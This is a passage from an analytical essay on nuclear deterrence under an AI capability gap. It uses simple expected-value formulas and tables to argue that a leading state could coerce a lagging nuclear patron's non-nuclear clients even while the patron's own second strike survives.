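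Submarines are a serious obstacle to destroying a nuclear arsenal all at once. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, through water that blocks radar, for vessels designed to be quieter than the noise around them. AI could combine readings from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the submarines' owner could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy every submarine. If it had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one survived.

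The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in a disarming strike, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even without AGI, the weaker state could respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

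*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible mainly because of their cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country cannot win by building interceptors. AI that took over most design and management work might cut the leading country's price per interceptor to $100,000, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leading country might then afford enough radar satellites to track submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

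This forecast is demanding even by Pimpale's own figures, which come from two American rocket companies. Research and administration account for about half of spending at the first and 70% at the second. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of about two at the first company and three at the second. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, by about four-fifths at the first and two-thirds at the second. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, which AI could also make cheaper.

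*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, takes a position between these two. It argues that a leader probably could not destroy every weapon at once, but that a first strike combined with missile defences might plausibly succeed. Nuclear weapons would then give a lagging state time, which is useful only if the state has its own AI to improve its forces. The essay therefore predicts that China would keep its deterrent against an American lead, but that Russia would be in trouble and smaller nuclear powers even more so.

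The essay also describes how a leader could get around nuclear deterrence by making a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. In the earlier example, a patron with even odds of saving a client worth 100 gained 30 by fighting, before counting any nuclear risk. If the leader takes only a tenth of the client's territory, worth 10, the patron would lose 15 by fighting for it. The leader might therefore take the whole territory in ten steps without the patron ever fighting.

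A patron can guard against this by treating the first small seizure as the start of a series, which puts the full 100 at stake again. The essay concedes that it is very hard to predict when a demand stops being small enough, because leaders may react to a minor provocation out of personal honour or fear for their position.

### Safe at home, exposed abroad

Near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could use economic, information or cyber power to coerce its nuclear peers, and perhaps non-nuclear states too, without a disarming strike. Winter-Levy's answer concerned nuclear-armed opponents. He thought new forms of competition might get around nuclear weapons, but said that the United States and South Korea, which together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, have little ability to make it give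 way on issues it cares about.

His answer is a reason to think that an AI leader could not dictate to the patron. It does not follow that the patron's clients would be safe. Suppose the leader's AI gives the patron only a 20% chance of winning a conventional war. A patron that values its homeland at 4,000 will still accept a nuclear risk of

(0.2 × 4,000 − 20)/10,000 = 7.8%

to defend it. For a client worth 100, the same formula gives zero.

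Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe much the same division in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They argue that if nuclear arsenals remain secure, a country that alone has AGI could start proxy fights with impunity. Wars might become much more common around the world without much more danger of all-out nuclear war. If the United States fell behind, it could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe".

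By convention, nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars. Russia's threats over Ukraine show that this convention is weak, at least when one of the nuclear powers is fighting with its own army. A lagging patron might make similar threats for a client if it cared enough about that client.

Goldstein and Salib's argument closely resembles Snyder's, but they do not name the paradox. Johnson applies it by name to war fought with AI, but both sides in his scenarios have advanced systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas that strategists can still use to think about AI. A limited search found no author who applies the paradox by name to an AI leader coercing the clients of a lagging nuclear patron. The calculation below is therefore an original, untested inference from these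 arguments.

### The calculation with an AI lead

In the original example, the leader and the patron each had a 50% chance of winning, valued the client at 100, lost 20 by fighting and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. Each had a tolerable risk of 0.3%. Suppose an AI lead raises the leader's chance of winning to 80% and cuts its losses from fighting to 10. Its tolerable risk becomes

(0.8 × 100 − 10)/10,000 = 0.7%

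and the patron's becomes

(0.2 × 100 − 20)/10,000 = 0.

The patron values the client as much as the leader does, but it no longer has any reason to fight. To match the leader's tolerance of 0.7%, it would have to value the client at 450. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger leads, keeping the patron's own losses from fighting at 20.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's losses from fighting | Leader's tolerable risk | Patron's tolerable risk | Value at which the patron matches the leader |
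|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 100 |
| 60% | 18 | 0.42% | 0.2% | 155 |
| 70% | 15 | 0.55% | 0.1% | 250 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.7% | 0 | 450 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.85% | None | 1,050 |

The figures in the last column rise at an increasing rate. If the leader's chance of winning goes from 50% to 60%, the patron must value the client 1.5 times as much as before to make up the difference. If it goes from 80% to 90%, the patron must value the client more than twice as much as before. Caring more makes little difference for a patron that will probably lose, because it has so small a chance of saving the client.

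Improving the leader's odds of winning matters more here than reducing its losses. If AI only cut those losses from 20 to 10, the leader's tolerable risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the patron's would stay the same. If AI only improved the leader's odds to 80%, the leader's tolerable risk would rise to 0.6%, and the patron's would fall to zero.

AI might also help the leader limit the damage from nuclear retaliation. If the harm it expects falls from 10,000 to 5,000, the risk it will tolerate doubles to 1.4%, and the patron has to value the client at 800 to match it. A loss of 5,000 would still be fifty times larger than the prize, so the patron would keep much of its power to deter an attack on itself. Its clients could therefore lose their protection well before anyone managed to disarm it, even if its second strike would survive.

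### What AI could do to each part of the calculation

Autonomous weapons and better targeting would mainly affect the chance of winning. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but also helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He guesses that advanced AI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, because troops have to cross open ground to take territory. If only the leading state has advanced AI, the lagging patron's ally gets none of this benefit.

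Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that fast AI-controlled drone swarms could overwhelm local defences, but expects opponents to adapt. In Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming systems and simple netting. Modern battlefield firepower is so heavy that few systems survive for long, so the leader would have to keep replacing them. A factory that can replace 1,000 drones a week would be of limited help to an army that loses 2,000. AI may therefore reduce the number of soldiers the leader loses without making the war cheap.

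Cyber operations could improve the leader's odds without destroying much. Fearon thinks a state able to protect its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems could gain a great deal, at least in the short run, but he does not know whether such a one-sided advantage is realistic. If both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be sure its weapons will work when needed, and that uncertainty might discourage the leader from attacking.

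A leading state whose economy AI has greatly enlarged could put pressure on the patron's ally without fighting, by offering it trade and credit or cutting them off. The patron's nuclear weapons are of little use against an embargo, and a patron that has fallen behind economically may not be able to replace the lost trade. Winter-Levy described the poor record of sanctions and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states, but the same methods may work better against a small state without nuclear weapons.

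With better intelligence, the leader could identify which promises to test. In the earlier example of a possible bluff, pressing the client was worthwhile if the leader put the chance that the patron would back down above about 29%. Suppose the leader puts it at 20% and leaves the client alone, then acquires an AI system that correctly identifies both bluffs and sincere promises 80% of the time. If the system classifies the promise as a bluff, the chance that it is one rises to 50%, which is high enough to make pressing the client worthwhile.

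Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. A leader might trust a similar system much sooner to judge whether a patron would keep its promise, because a mistake would mean losing some prestige rather than several cities. But the system may not reach even 80% accuracy. Fearon argues that AI will not be able to predict events that depend on countless small interactions, such as whether a war will turn nuclear. A patron's president may not know before the crisis whether they would fight, in which case there is no secret decision for the system to discover.

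AI might do little to make territory more valuable once the leader has it. Weisiger points out that the United States had enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects AI propaganda to make people suspicious of any message that suits the occupier, which could strengthen nationalist resistance. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80% and its losses are 10, but resistance cuts the value of the prize from 100 to 60. The leader's tolerable risk is 0.38%, only slightly more than without an AI lead.

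Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that expectations about AI can matter as much as its real capabilities. A leader that expects an 80% chance of winning and losses of 10 will accept a 0.7% risk of nuclear war. If the true figures are 60% and 20, it should accept no more than 0.4%. Exaggerated claims about military AI could therefore create some of the same danger as a real lead, including wars that the leader regrets.

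### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI capability would let the first country to reach it overpower everyone else, as forecasts of AI dominance often assume. In their illustration, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a country only one level behind could still resist. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that if AI improves military power gradually, rivals can develop their own systems and stay roughly equal.

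Military adoption takes time as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a country is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Fearon similarly points out that even with a brilliant new design for a drone swarm, somebody has to build the factories, settle thousands of practical questions and teach an army to use the drones.

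Suppose the leader develops a new capability today and takes three years to put it into service. If the patron develops the same capability a year later and also takes three years, the leader's advantage on the battlefield lasts one year. If the patron takes six years to put it into service, the advantage lasts four. Three of those four years come from the patron's slower adoption and one from its lag in research.

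The patron may not have to make every discovery itself, because it could steal a model or train its own on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. But a stolen model is little use to a country without the chips to run it at scale or the experts to improve it.

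A small lead may also grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that better AI could speed up the development of still better AI, until it became practically impossible for others to catch up. If the leader's AI doubled in capability every six months and the patron's every year, a twofold lead would become sixteenfold in three years. If both doubled every year, the lead would stay twofold, and the leader would have much less reason to expect an easy victory.

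According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, China has its own AI industry, but Russia has almost no ability to compete unless another country provides it with chips and models. An American lead as large as the calculation assumes is therefore much easier to imagine over Russia than over China. To gain a lead of its own, China would first have to overtake the United States, which Katzke and Futerman considered uniquely well placed to develop superintelligence.

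None of these judgements is an estimate of the chance of winning a war. Rankings of AI models compare test scores, and there is no accepted way to convert a test score into a battlefield result. In June 2026, Pimpale expected the dangerous fall in military costs only by the mid-2030s. The 80% in the calculation is therefore an assumption about a possible future and is not based on a measured gap.

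The delay between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download, does not measure a gap between states either. A Chinese company can publish one model and keep a better one to itself, and officials in Moscow can download an American open model as easily as officials in Washington can. A state with enough chips need not use models that are further behind the best closed ones than this delay, but the delay does not show how well that state's army can use them.

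### An American lead and a Chinese lead

If the United States leads in AI, the exposed clients are partners of Russia and China. The lead might change Russia's behaviour very little. The United States already had overwhelming conventional superiority over Serbia, Syria and Iran, and Russia did not go to war with it over any of them. AI might make American attacks on Russia's partners cheaper or more precise, but it might not make a defeated government accept a settlement.

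The effect would be larger where the conventional balance is close today. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States wants to push for Taiwan's independence from China. The United States could use AI to build overwhelming conventional strength and to persuade the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat.

But China regards Taiwan as its own territory rather than a client, so it might value the island at far more than the 450 that the weaker side needs in the calculation. If it valued Taiwan at 600, its tolerable risk would be 1% even with a 20% chance of winning, compared with 0.7% for an American government that valued the outcome at 100. An American lead would therefore be least useful for coercing China over Taiwan, the issue it cares about most.

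The same lead would protect America's own allies. If AI gives the United States an 80% chance of defending an ally worth 100 and cuts U.S. losses to 10, the tolerable risk for the United States is 0.7%, and an attacker with a 20% chance of success has no reason to fight. An AI leader can be both an attacker and a patron, and it may care more about keeping what it has than taking more.

If China leads in AI, the lagging patron is the United States, which has many more treaty allies than either Russia or China. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI-assisted targeting disables American forces in the western Pacific at the start. This would keep much of America's strength out of the battle and lower its chance of saving Taiwan.

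Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the region. Fearon says the United States and its partners could use existing technology to make their own missiles much harder to destroy. They could put the missiles on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, as nuclear powers do to protect their second-strike capability. This would take time, so it would help to start before China gained any lead.

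Treaties and stationed troops would protect some American clients better than others. As before, let F be what the patron would lose by staying out. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, a patron that values its client at 100 becomes the more determined side once F exceeds 70.

| Client of the lagging patron | F | Patron's tolerable risk | Leader's tolerable risk | Leader's tolerable risk with damage limitation |
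|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty and no troops | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Small force, little public reaction to its loss | 30 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Treaty that the patron's whole alliance system depends on | 100 | 1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The treaty in the last row is strong enough to withstand the conventional effects of the AI lead, but not if the leader can also halve the damage from nuclear retaliation. Taiwan, which has no firm American guarantee and no tripwire force, is closest to the first row. Japan, which has both a treaty and American bases, is probably closest to the last. These positions depend on both the patron's leaders and the client. A president who openly doubted alliances would lower F for every ally at once.

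A patron's troops stationed in a client state can also limit what the leading state attacks, as Russian forces seem to have done in Syria. More accurate AI targeting might weaken this protection, because the leading state could hit the client's forces while sparing the patron's. The patron would then have less reason to enter the war.

### What the clients could do

A client that no longer trusts its patron could try to get its own nuclear weapons. Fearon uses North Korea to show why this is tempting. The country has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion even without a powerful ally.

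In the example, suppose the client values its survival at 4,000 and has a 20% chance of holding off the leader. Its tolerable risk is 7.8%, the same as the patron's for its own homeland. If the client's few bombs could do the leader 2,000 worth of harm, the leader's tolerable risk is 70/2,000, or 3.5%. The client then tolerates more risk than the leader and should be able to deter a conquest. If the leader wants only a border district worth 100, however, the client's tolerable risk falls to zero, so a small arsenal might save the country but leave its border districts unprotected.

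A leading state with advanced AI would also find such an arsenal easier to destroy than a large one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers small nuclear powers more exposed to a disarming strike because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. The client could be attacked even before it finished its first bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and better surveillance might make a secret programme harder to hide. However, Fearon thinks AGI might make it easier for more states to develop nuclear weapons.

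Buying AI from another country is a less dangerous option. If the purchase reduced the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 60% and raised the leader's losses to 18, the leader's tolerable risk would fall to 0.42%. The patron's would rise from zero to 0.2% without any improvement in its own AI, because the client's better defences would give it more reason to join the fight. But a lagging patron may have no advanced AI to sell, and a client that relied on a third country's systems could lose them if that country changed its policy, just as it could lose its patron's support.

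Clients could also ask the leader to accept limits on its AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses rules that AI chips would enforce. Some would assure other states that a country's AI development would not threaten their sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifted. A guarantee that covered only nuclear deterrents would preserve the stalemate between leader and patron but leave the clients as exposed as before. The clients would need separate limits, for example on the use of autonomous conventional weapons against them. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that benefited only the lagging side.

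Many clients might choose to accommodate the leader. Suppose the patron stays out, and the leader and client each value the disputed territory at 100 and would each lose 20 by fighting. With even odds, each can expect to gain 30 from a war, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives the leader between 30 and 70. If AI raises the leader's chance of winning to 80% and cuts its losses to 10, the leader can expect to gain 70 from a war and the client can expect to gain nothing. The leader's share of a peaceful division then rises to between 70 and 100.

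A settlement is possible in both cases, so an AI lead would not necessarily cause more wars. The client may give up more territory, let the leader choose the client's trading partners, or close the patron's bases. War would become more likely if the client did not believe the lead was real, or if it expected each concession to bring another demand. A leader that wanted to take territory without fighting would therefore have reason to show the client what its weapons could do and to promise credibly that it would make no further demands.
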